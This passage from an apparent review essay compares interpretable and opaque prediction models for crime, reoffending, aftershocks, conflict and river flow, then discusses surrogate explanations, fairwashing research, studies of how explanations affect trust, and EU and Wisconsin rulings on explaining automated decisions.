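For assault and homicide, SIRUS is the least accurate ten-component model, with an AUC 0.04 below the EBM's. Given 100 pairs of one violent and one quiet case, SIRUS would rank about 18 the wrong way round and the EBM about 14. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana interpret the gap as 4 per cent more observations misclassified, but the AUC measures only how well a model ranks such pairs. The lasso is within 0.02 of the best model for every type of crime, while SIRUS is 0.07 behind on theft, so an agency should try several kinds of readable model before deciding that it needs an opaque one.

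The EBM is partly readable. Anyone can look at its curve for one input, but it has too many curves to keep in mind at once. It did at least as well as XGBoost on all five types of crime, so the four-point gap comes mostly from keeping a model short.

The test may have been fairly easy. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana held back a fifth of the data but don't say whether it came from later months. If they split the data at random, a model could have trained on a square's March and May records and then been tested on its April record. This would help models that memorise which places are dangerous. The FasterRisk scorecard for assault and homicide gives five points to each of two numbered squares and no more than two to anything else. Those points may improve the predictions, but they don't explain why the squares are dangerous.

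A readable model can also reveal problems that its accuracy score does not show. One rule in the SIRUS model, which has an AUC of 0.82, estimates the risk of assault or homicide at 0.4 per cent where "median age" is below a threshold and 18 per cent where it is above. This is a suspiciously large effect for age. The researchers divided census figures among the squares in proportion to area, which works for a count of residents but not for a median. A low "median age" may therefore mean only that the square is a small part of a large, thinly populated census area.

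In *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020) made long-term predictions of robberies in Dallas for squares 200 feet wide. Their random forest greatly outperformed two popular methods, one that smooths past crimes into a map and another that scores places by nearby features such as liquor stores. But it only slightly outperformed a count of earlier crimes in each square. Even a forest given only the squares' map coordinates predicted very well. Robberies in Dallas evidently stay in much the same places for years, so a simple count captures most of what is predictable.

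The six-month average did much worse in Newark, probably because most squares had no recent assaults or robberies and the average could not rank them. It came within four points of the best model for vehicle theft, which was far more common.

### Reoffending in Florida and Kentucky

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han, Rudin and colleagues, 2020) compares models that predict whether people facing criminal charges will offend again. The researchers used records of 1,954 people in Broward County, Florida, and 250,778 in Kentucky to predict six kinds of reoffending within six months and within two years. For each outcome, they split the people into five groups and tested the models on each group in turn after training them on the other four.

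In Broward, the differences between the best models were too small to be meaningful. In predicting any new charge within two years, the best model classed as opaque had an AUC of 0.670 and the EBM had 0.664, while a single model's AUC typically varied by 0.02 or more between test groups. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.631.

Kentucky has enough data to separate the models. These are the AUCs for three of the twelve outcomes:

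| | Any crime, two years | Violent crime, six months | Misdemeanour, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.759 | 0.847 | 0.774 |
| EBM | 0.751 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| Decision tree | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.760 |
| Additive stumps | 0.748 | 0.836 | 0.751 |
| RiskSLIM scorecard | 0.708 | 0.810 | 0.705 |

XGBoost did best on all twelve outcomes, but the best interpretable model was never more than 1.5 points behind. The additive stumps model adds up the effects of simple thresholds, such as being 24 or younger. To predict any crime within two years, it used 28 thresholds.

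RiskSLIM, which produces a scorecard short enough to fill in by hand, was between 2.7 and 6.9 points behind XGBoost. Its scorecard for predicting any crime within two years gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. It can therefore assign only four risk levels, about 12, 27, 50 and 73 per cent. A 19-year-old and a 60-year-old who each have one prior arrest both get 12 per cent, although younger people in Kentucky were more likely to reoffend.

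Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can perform just as well as opaque ones. This is nearly true of the EBM in Kentucky, but not of the scorecard, the model a judge could most easily check. The decision trees are also less readable than their name suggests, because they were allowed up to ten levels of questions, enough for 1,024 different endings.

The Kentucky data covered 128 times as many people as the Broward data, so they also help test whether Rudin's argument weakens as data accumulate. The opaque model's lead became consistent in Kentucky but stayed small. Moving a model to a new place reduced accuracy more than choosing an interpretable model did. When Wang and colleagues predicted any new charge within two years in Broward, opaque models trained in Kentucky scored 3.5 to 6 points lower than the same kinds of model trained locally. A court choosing between a local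 EBM and an XGBoost model from another state would probably do better with the EBM.

### Aftershocks

None of these three studies tested a recurrent network, but An and colleagues compared their partly readable crime model, GeoPro-Net, with opaque networks, and it performed comparably. A dispute over earthquake aftershocks shows how a deep network can seem necessary until someone tries a good simple model.

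In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks would occur. Its inputs were estimates of how the main earthquake had changed the stress in the surrounding rock. On earthquakes outside the training data, the network had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for a standard measure called the Coulomb stress change.

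Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, matched the network's accuracy with a two-parameter logistic regression. The regression could use the distance from the fault rupture and the fault's average slip instead of the stress calculations.

One defence of the network is that DeVries and colleagues used it to look for a simple physical rule. They found that any one of three simple measures of stress change accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in its predictions. On this view, the network was useful because it helped identify simpler measures that could replace it. Mignan and Broccardo object that the same research group had already found in 2017, without deep learning, that such measures predicted aftershocks about as well as the network did. The objection seems right about accuracy, since the network's large lead came from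 comparing it with a weak baseline.

### Conflict forecasters that show their reasons

A similar problem affects the most impressive recent result for an interpretable conflict forecaster. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to 12 months ahead, with a separate model for each country or map square. Each model first multiplies every input by a gate value, which training pushes towards zero unless the input helps the forecast. An attention network then combines the remaining inputs, and a final layer estimates both the expected deaths and the chance that deaths will exceed a set level.

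DynAttn was tested on the 12 months from August 2024, in 191 countries and 13,110 squares about 50 kilometres wide. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in deaths per month. This measure gives large errors extra weight.

| | Countries, month 1 | Countries, month 7 | Countries, month 12 | Squares, month 1 | Squares, month 7 | Squares, month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynAttn | 105 | 404 | 278 | 4.99 | 50.11 | 10.96 |
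| LSTM | 406 | 573 | 569 | 8.65 | 49.97 | 14.56 |
| ViEWS ensemble | 282 | 531 | 505 | 10.43 | 50.05 | 14.30 |

There are good reasons to doubt the comparison in which the interpretable model cut the LSTM's error by half or more, so it isn't strong evidence for Rudin's view. One rival model produced errors of up to 6 × 10⁵³ deaths, and another's were often infinite. Any forecasting service would have fixed or capped such forecasts. The researchers left them in, so they may not have tuned the LSTM carefully either.

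The comparison with ViEWS may also be unfair. Iacus and colleagues count deaths from all organised violence, including fighting between criminal groups. Some ViEWS models forecast only deaths in fighting that involves a government. If the test used one of those models, ViEWS would have a large error for Mexico, which had about 10,000 deaths in the test year, because most of those deaths were not of the kind the model forecasts.

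DynAttn is also hard to interpret. Each of its country models has about 888,000 parameters, most of them in the attention network. A user can see which gates are open, close one to measure how much the error grows, or raise an input by 10 per cent to see how the forecast changes. These tests show which inputs affect the forecast, but not how the model combines them.

Oddly, the forecasts for Mexico and Rwanda responded most strongly to a measure of how efficiently industry uses water. Each country has its own model, so a slowly changing figure like this may just be a proxy for time. An analyst can at least see this dependence and question it.

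ShapeFinder, the model in Schincariol's *The geometry of conflict* (2026), is much easier to interpret. It uses only data on past deaths. It searches the historical record for patterns of violence in space and time that resemble an area's recent pattern, and bases its forecast on what followed them.

The search depends on how the model measures similarity. Suppose one area had six deaths in a single square last month. In a second area, the six deaths were one square further east, and in a third they were five squares further east. In a square-by-square comparison, the second and third areas are equally different from the first. ShapeFinder uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one pattern into another. Moving six deaths by one square takes 6 units of work and moving them by five squares takes 30, so the second area matches the first much more closely than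 the third does. The same principle lets the model match conflicts that spread at different speeds.

For the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023, ShapeFinder's matches included earlier violence in Algeria, Egypt and the area around Mali and Niger. An analyst who knows those conflicts can judge whether they are good precedents, and can reject one that ended because of a peace deal if nobody expects one here. ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares on that border, and ShapeFinder predicted that many in each of 8. In the end, 7 squares had that many. This is only one case, and similar totals don't prove that ShapeFinder picked the right squares. But Schincariol reports that ShapeFinder was more accurate than the ViEWS ensemble overall.

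That result is plausible because wars tend to continue, which is also why recent deaths alone could reproduce most of the ViEWS forecasts. However, ShapeFinder starts by looking for areas with deaths in the previous 12 months, so it has little data to use in a peaceful country that is about to have a war, where an early warning would be most valuable.

### Why rivers have been different

River forecasting is the clearest case of a deep network having an advantage in accuracy. In the tests by Frame and colleagues, the LSTM was much more accurate than both traditional models. A weak baseline is unlikely to explain this gap, because hydrologists have spent decades improving those models.

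Much of the difference probably comes from how the models get their information about the past. In Newark, the researchers summarised past crime before fitting any model, using figures such as average crime over the last two, three and six months. A ten-term model can use such a summary as easily as XGBoost can. A river's response to today's rain depends on months of snowfall, melting and drying, and an LSTM learns its own summary of that history. A short model given only the raw weather would have to grow to hundreds of terms to do the same.

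The accuracy given up also depends on how predictable the outcome is. Whether a person commits a crime depends on many things that no database records, so even the best model in Kentucky leaves much unexplained, and a more complex model can find few additional patterns. River flow follows physical laws and has long daily records, so a flexible model has more real structure to learn.

The aftershock case shows, though, that predicting a physical process isn't enough to justify a deep network. That network received a set of stress changes for each location instead of a long sequence, and one or two numbers contained nearly all the useful information. Deep networks seem most likely to be worth the added complexity when the outcome depends on a long history that people have not already summarised well.

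This explanation is still uncertain because the crime and river studies made different comparisons. The crime studies compared short models with larger ones on the same prepared inputs, while the river studies compared LSTMs with traditional, hand-designed hydrological models. Some of the accuracy gap in the river studies may reflect the limits of those designs. Wang and Gupta's small networks of water-conserving buckets also predicted well, so interpretable river models may still have room to improve.

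Two experiments would help settle the question. Researchers could give a short river model good summaries of snow and soil moisture and see how far it closes the gap. They could also train an LSTM on Newark's full sequence of recorded crimes and see whether it beats the ten-term lasso. If the lasso still came within two points, the police would have little reason to use the LSTM.

### What average scores can hide

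A small gap in average accuracy can be serious if the lost accuracy is in the cases that matter most. Suppose two models each rank 1,000 days by flood risk, and the river floods on ten of them. The first model ranks all ten floods just below 50 quiet days. The second ranks nine floods at the top and the tenth below 500 quiet days. Each model ranks a quiet day above a flood in 500 of the 9,900 possible pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.949. If the agency can issue only 20 warnings, the first model catches no floods and the second catches nine. If it can issue 60, the first catches all ten and the second still misses one, which could be the most severe.

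The Newark results show a milder version of this. The test data had 716 square-months (one square in one month) with an assault or homicide. If a city could act on only the riskiest 10 per cent of all square-months, the EBM would identify about 280 of the 716, and the ten-component models about 220 to 235. A gap of two to four points in AUC thus means identifying roughly 15 to 20 per cent fewer of the violent square-months. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana warn against relying on such figures, because the highest-risk places are the easiest to predict and can make any model look good, but a city with a limited budget would be choosing among those places.

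The Newark scores also don't reflect severity. A month with one assault counts the same as a month with three homicides. Because assaults are much more common, a model could predict homicides poorly and still score well.

Interpretable models don't always fall further behind on rarer outcomes. In Kentucky, the rarest outcome was violent reoffending within six months, which occurred in 0.7 per cent of people. It also had the smallest gap between XGBoost and the best interpretable model, at 0.4 points, although the scorecard was 3.7 points behind XGBoost.

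Opaque models can also fail on the same extreme event as other models. In month 7 of the conflict test, DynAttn, the LSTM and ViEWS had almost identical errors of about 50 deaths per square. An error of about 5,700 deaths in a single square would be enough to produce that figure across all 13,110 squares. The three models may have missed the same outbreak, in which case the score is almost no guide to their accuracy elsewhere.

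The LSTM was more accurate for rivers on average, but the National Water Model was slightly better at some of the rarer flood peaks. An agency choosing between an LSTM and an interpretable model should therefore count the severe floods each model would have missed at the agency's warning level, both on its own rivers and on similar ones.

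## How surrogates affect the people who rely on them

Giving a duty forecaster a surrogate that closely matches an accurate network may not improve the forecaster's decisions. It may well increase the forecaster's trust in the network, which is much easier to measure than decision quality. Suppose 80 of a network's 100 forecasts are good enough to act on. Without the surrogate's explanations, a forecaster accepts 70 of the good forecasts and 10 of the 20 bad ones. With them, the forecaster accepts all 100. The forecaster trusts the network more but still makes the right choice 80 times, and now acts on all 20 bad forecasts instead of 10.

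A supplier could also choose, among surrogates that match a network about equally well, the one that inspires the most trust.

### Fairwashing

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean creating the false impression that a model is fair. They imagine a company that fears an audit or a lawsuit over an unfair model. Instead of revealing the model, the company presents a simple surrogate that agrees with it in most cases but treats different groups more equally. Aïvodji and colleagues measure unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a particular prediction.

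Suppose a network sorts 1,000 arrested people into high and low risk. Half of them belong to group A and half to group B, and 200 people in each group have a prior arrest. The network labels people as high risk if they have a prior arrest and belong to group A, although the law prohibits any use of group membership. Among those with a prior arrest, 180 people in group A live in the north of the city, compared with 20 in group B. In addition, 150 of those in group A rent their homes, compared with 50 in group B. The company could offer any of these one-rule surrogates:

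| Rule for "high risk" | High risk in group A | High risk in group B | Gap | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own rule | 200 | 0 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Prior arrest and lives in the north | 180 | 20 | 0.32 | 96% |
| Prior arrest and rents a home | 150 | 50 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Prior arrest | 200 | 200 | 0 | 80% |

The rule about the north uses only permitted variables and agrees with the network on 960 people. Anyone who read it would think the network bases its output on where people live. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that such a rule can even match the original model perfectly if its permitted variable is perfectly correlated with the prohibited one.

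Hiding the gap between the groups is harder than hiding the variable, because a close copy has to label nearly the same people as high risk. With two groups of 500, changing one person's label in group A changes that group's high-risk rate by 1/500 but the overall agreement by only 1/1,000. Each percentage point of disagreement can therefore narrow the gap by at most two points. Halving a gap of 0.40 lowers fidelity by at least ten points, which is how much the rule about renting lowers it.

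Aïvodji and colleagues automate the search with an algorithm called LaundryML. It looks for rule lists, which are if-then rules that a person applies in order until one fits, and gives each list a penalty:

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × gap + λ × number of rules

A larger β puts more weight on looking fair and less on matching the original model, while λ keeps the list short. LaundryML finds the list with the lowest penalty, removes one of that list's conditions from the available set, and searches again. Repeating this gives the company dozens of candidate lists to choose from.

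The researchers tried LaundryML on two random forests. One predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, with a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The best surrogate had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the forest on 90.8 per cent of people. The other forest predicted reoffending in Florida, with a racial gap of 0.17. The best surrogate had a gap of 0.080 but agreed with the forest on only 74.8 per cent of people, so an auditor who insisted on high fidelity would have rejected it.

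Explanations of single decisions are even easier to abuse, because a surrogate that has to explain only one decision has few other predictions to match. For each of 2,634 women rejected by the income model, Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list that also rejected her but had no gap between men and women among the people most similar to her.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the exercise with four data sets and several kinds of opaque model. Their logistic regression surrogates had less than half the unfairness of the original models but still agreed with them on more than 92 per cent of cases for income, 96 for bank marketing, 90 for credit default and 81 for reoffending. The credit result is less alarming than it looks, because the original gaps were 0.04 or smaller, so there was little unfairness to conceal. The reoffending models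 had the largest gaps, with a racial difference in predictions of around 0.25, and their surrogates had the lowest fidelity.

The surrogates also closely matched model outputs for people whose data had not been used to build them, and even matched models they were not built for. One surrogate matched its original neural network in 95 per cent of cases, and three other kinds of model in 93 to 95 per cent. A company could therefore replace its model and keep showing people the same explanation.

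### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court.

The researchers then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a classifier that did the opposite. They made it readable so they could show some students its actual rules, and they built three surrogates of it to show the others. Each of the 41 students saw one version and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

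| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Agreement with the classifier | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The surrogate with the highest fidelity inspired the least trust, so fidelity can't explain these differences. Leaving out race and gender was enough to gain most students' trust, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each version had only about ten readers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference between one in ten and seven in ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

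The students said whether they would deploy the model, but did not use it to decide bail cases. The experiment therefore shows that a misleading surrogate can lead people to approve a model they would otherwise reject, but not how it would affect their later decisions. A supplier could deceive a flood agency in the same way, by providing a surrogate that replaces a rain gauge known to be unreliable in storms with a neighbouring one.

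### When the explanation is correct

Even a perfectly accurate explanation may not improve decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats using a simple linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which, for example, added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, but everyone saw the same flats and predictions. Since the formula was the model itself, these results matter as much for inherently interpretable forecasters as for surrogates.

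In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at working out what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's. On ordinary flats, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions.

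The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it an absurd $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see the formula had the information needed to spot the problem, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see it. The same thing happened in a second experiment that used prices typical of the United States as a whole. For a less unusual flat with two bathrooms, both groups departed from the model's prediction by similar amounts.

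Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat itself. In their fourth experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula without this message again corrected the model less, but those who saw both did about as well as everyone else. This fits the idea of distraction. So does the finding from the first two experiments that people who saw the eight-input formula were the worst at anticipating the model and made the largest errors on ordinary flats.

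The participants were members of the public, and a duty forecaster would probably notice unusual weather sooner than they noticed unusual flats. Still, a screen that divides a forecast of 124 cubic metres per second among several flood concepts gives a busy forecaster more to look at. A forecaster who is studying the concepts could easily miss a rain gauge that has been reporting zero all night.

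### Police officers and crime forecasts

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, studied explanations of crime forecasts with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose where to send a patrol, saw an AI assistant's choice and then made a final decision. The assistant gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both.

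Officers who got both kinds of explanation rated their trust at about 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But they were no better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. About three officers saw each version, so one or two unusually trusting people could account for the difference in ratings. The larger group of participants, with 45 people for each version, provides better evidence. Explanations did not measurably improve these participants' use of the advice or raise their trust, although participants rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than none.

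Out of eight rounds, the officers chose correctly in about four and the public in about three. The assistant was right in four, and the investigation notes pointed to the right place in five. On average, the officers did about as well as if they had accepted every suggestion, and slightly worse than if they had ignored the assistant and followed the notes.

This study was a hard test for explanations because they may have contained little that could reveal a bad suggestion. The assistant was a simulation, and the researchers decided in advance which places counted as correct and wrote the explanations from a template. A surrogate of a real forecaster might contain more information that could reveal a bad suggestion, but people would still have to use it critically. Twelve members of the public said they went along with the assistant when an explanation was hard to follow.

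*INSIGHTS* (2026) tested explanations of time-series predictors, which are closer to the models in question. Its 103 participants saw example cases chosen to summarise how a predictor behaved, and then tried to identify that behaviour. Those who saw examples chosen by a new method were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw examples chosen by an older method, ProtoDash, and 33 per cent for guessing. The difference between the methods could be chance (p = 0.08), but both groups did much better than guessing. This is good evidence that people can learn how a time-series model behaves from a summary. It doesn't show that they would use the model's predictions better, and in the flat-price experiments the people who understood the model best did not use its predictions better.

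### What weather forecasters want to know

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, 2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters about two experimental AI products. One estimated the chance of severe hail, and the other predicted the type of storm. The forecasters read about each aspect of a product and said whether it made the product seem more or less trustworthy.

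Test results on past weather made the product seem more trustworthy to 14 of the 16 forecasters, and a description of the modelling technique did so for 13. Information about its training and information about its developers each did so for 11. Before the interviews, at least half of the forecasters had rated it essential to know how a product fails, and most wanted to examine its predictions for past cases.

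These answers partly support relying on tested accuracy alone. One forecaster said that if a model performed well, there was no need to know what was in it. Another distrusted black boxes but also wanted evidence of performance, asking to see a model "in action" before believing it. However, all 16 forecasters considered it essential or useful to know why a product works or fails while they were learning to use it. One wanted to look up the inputs behind a storm prediction that had appeared in an unexpected place, and a flood surrogate is meant to provide this kind of information.

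The forecasters have little time during severe weather, and one of them wanted an explanation of how the model worked as part of training before the season, rather than on the day. A global surrogate would suit this well because hydrologists could study it in a quiet month.

More worryingly, a forecaster said that knowing how a product combined its inputs would make it unnecessary to check the other variables separately. This would save time, but a forecaster might catch a mistake through those checks. If an explanation leads people to skip them, it could have the same effect as the formula in the flat-price experiments.

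Cains and colleagues asked forecasters for their opinions of the products but did not test how forecasters used them, so the 14 out of 16 figure measures stated trust. The products also predicted storms, not river levels. Emergency managers, who may have to order an evacuation, could want different information, such as how often similar warnings have been false alarms.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

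Supporters of surrogates can reply that fairwashing works only on people who depend on the supplier's explanation. Independent auditors could build their own surrogates or, better, test the original model. In the example of the 1,000 arrested people, an auditor who ran the network would find the gap of 0.40 immediately. The auditor could then find the cause by changing a person's group while keeping everything else the same.

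The first fairwashing study gives good evidence for this reply. Its researchers ran an auditing tool on both the original models and the surrogates. Gender ranked second in importance among the inputs to the income model but last in its surrogate, and race ranked fifth in the reoffending model but thirteenth in its surrogate. An auditor with access to the original models would therefore have seen how heavily they relied on gender and race, which the surrogates concealed.

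A supplier may refuse that access and let the auditor check only how well the surrogate matches the model on a new group of people. Aïvodji and colleagues found in 2021 that this check would miss most manipulated surrogates. They propose calculating the range of unfairness among surrogates that closely match the model. If all of these surrogates are about as unfair as the model, a supplier can't hide much by choosing among them. If the range is wide, a single fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair. The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, which fits with the income models being easier to fairwash. But an auditor needs the original model's predictions to calculate this range.

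Letting people compare several explanations has been tested only on a very small scale. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their law students explore different explanations of the bail classifier, using software that could show how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six (17 per cent) would have deployed it, compared with 9.1 per cent of students who saw the classifier itself and 88 per cent of those who saw the most misleading surrogate. The result is encouraging, but the earlier survey had already drawn the students' attention to race and gender. A flood forecaster who didn't suspect a particular gauge might never ask for an explanation that included it.

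None of these experiments directly tested the flood researchers' proposal to show past errors beside each explanation, but the flat-price study gives a hint. Before the main task in its first experiment, all participants practised on ten flats and saw the actual price of each, so they knew roughly how large the model's errors tended to be. Those who saw the formula still followed the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom flat too closely, probably because knowing the model's average error gives little warning about an extreme case.

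The message about unusual flats worked better, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested it by randomly assigning people to see it or not. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model. In their third experiment, which used that order, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as anyone else. But they did not compare the two orders within one experiment, so something else may have made the difference.

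An agency could test these effects on its own staff fairly cheaply. It could give duty forecasters fifty past forecasts, including some that the network got badly wrong, and ask each forecaster to decide whether to issue a warning. Some would see only the forecast, some would also see the surrogate's reasons, and others would see the forecast and reasons plus either past errors or an alert about unusual weather. The agency would then count the missed floods and false alarms in each group.

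## What accountable public decisions require of a surrogate

Even if such a trial showed that a surrogate's reasons help forecasters on average, an official may still have to account for one particular decision. The official's duties depend on whether the decision is about a person or a place. A parole board that keeps someone in prison has judged one individual, who can dispute the facts and ask for a different result. A flood warning goes to everyone in a valley and uses no facts about any of them as individuals. Residents need it early and in words they can act on. Arguments about the reasons for the decision usually come later, often because people have died.

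### The procedure actually applied

An important European ruling on automated decisions concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. It refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, but the information it sent her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The explanation therefore described a calculation with the opposite result from the one that led to the refusal, much like a surrogate whose output contradicts its teacher's.

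In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered a Vienna court's question about what a company owed a woman whose data it had used. It ruled that, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and the company need not disclose its full algorithm. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company sent her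 a result that differed from the real one, it must explain how it reached the real one.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not require all this, but it ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In some cases, then, only the authority or the court will be able to compare an explanation with the model.

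The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Police forces and criminal courts mostly handle personal data under a separate EU directive, so the ruling doesn't directly govern them. It is still a useful test for a parole model, because it addresses the problem a prisoner would have in challenging a score without knowing what produced it.

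### Whether an approximation is good enough

Supporters of surrogates can point out that any explanation the Court would accept has to leave something out. A network's full set of coefficients would fail the test, while a tree with three questions is concise and anyone can follow it. If the law calls for a simplified account of a complicated procedure, a surrogate seems to provide one.

The objection is that a surrogate can replace the procedure instead of simplifying it. A person given the earlier rule about living in the north of the city as an explanation would be wrong about which data the network used, and that is the first thing the Court says they must be able to understand.

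This objection seems decisive against giving out a surrogate's reasons unchecked, but a surrogate can still help an agency find an explanation that is true of the original network. Suppose a parole network estimates a prisoner's risk at 0.62, and the board treats anything above 0.50 as high. A surrogate tree attributes the high risk to three missed appointments with a probation officer. An analyst then runs the network again with one missed appointment instead of three and everything else unchanged.

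If the score falls to 0.44, the board can truthfully tell the prisoner that the network would have rated him below the line if he had missed only one appointment. If it falls only to 0.60, the surrogate's reason is wrong for him and the board shouldn't give it to him. Either way, what the board tells him depends on the network's own output, not on the surrogate's fidelity.

This test has limits. The altered record has to be possible, so an analyst who removes an appointment missed in March must also correct any later total that counts it. An agency could also find a dozen changes that bring the score below 0.50 and report only the least embarrassing one, which would be fairwashing on a small scale. The Court said only that a national court could find this kind of explanation sufficient, so a judge might well ask for more.

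A short scorecard meets the standard much more easily, because the board can hand over the items and the points. A readable model with hundreds of terms would still need a summary. A record of accurate forecasts doesn't meet the standard, because the prisoner can't learn from it which facts counted against him.

### A sentence in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk for misconduct before trial, reoffending and violence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because the company behind COMPAS treats its weights as a trade secret.

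The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as the figure of 12 previous arrests, and could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. Checking the answers could catch a clerk's miscount, but it could not show Loomis how much the 12 arrests had added to his score, if anything.

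The secrecy also left it unclear how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis claimed that it treats being male as a risk factor, while the state claimed that it only compares each person with others of the same sex. Without resolving the dispute, the court allowed the use of gender because it makes the scores more accurate. A surrogate fitted to the scores might not have resolved it either, since both methods could produce the same scores.

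The court did restrict how judges use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether they can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must carry written cautions, including that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about race, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

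The Court of Justice thus asks for an account of the model's procedure, while the Wisconsin court mainly asks how the judge reached the decision. A surrogate can't explain the judge's reasoning. If it reports that past arrests raised the score, a judge who cites both the score and that explanation has cited the same evidence twice. The judge can rely on the arrests themselves, but the criminal record already lists them, so the judge doesn't need a surrogate to identify them.

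The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because most judges could easily claim to have met it and nobody can check the claim. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that he had given the scores little or no weight. A provisional sentence that the judge wrote down before seeing the score would be much better evidence.

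### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates another right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's page *Article 86*, the right covers certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

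Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help, which the GDPR right often doesn't. But it may require less explanation of the model itself. A parole board could perhaps comply by explaining that the network's score was one of four factors and that two breaches of supervision weighed more. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, questioned how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but concluded that the new right could still be useful. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the board would have to explain why the network produced its score, and a tested counterfactual like the one about missed appointments would be valuable.

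The Act lists most of the relevant high-risk uses in Annex III. One entry covers assessing the risk that someone will become a victim of crime, and the European Commission's page *Law Enforcement* gives the example of systems that assess the risk of domestic violence. Another covers assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. The Act bans such predictions if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Annex III, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also includes systems that classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or prioritize their dispatch, and systems for emergency patient triage.

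Flood forecasting isn't on the list. The nearest entry, as summarised in INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems (Article 6(2))*, covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including the water supply. Article 86 excludes that entry from the right to an explanation. The table applies these rules to several uses, and the answers marked "probably" are interpretations that a regulator or court could reject.

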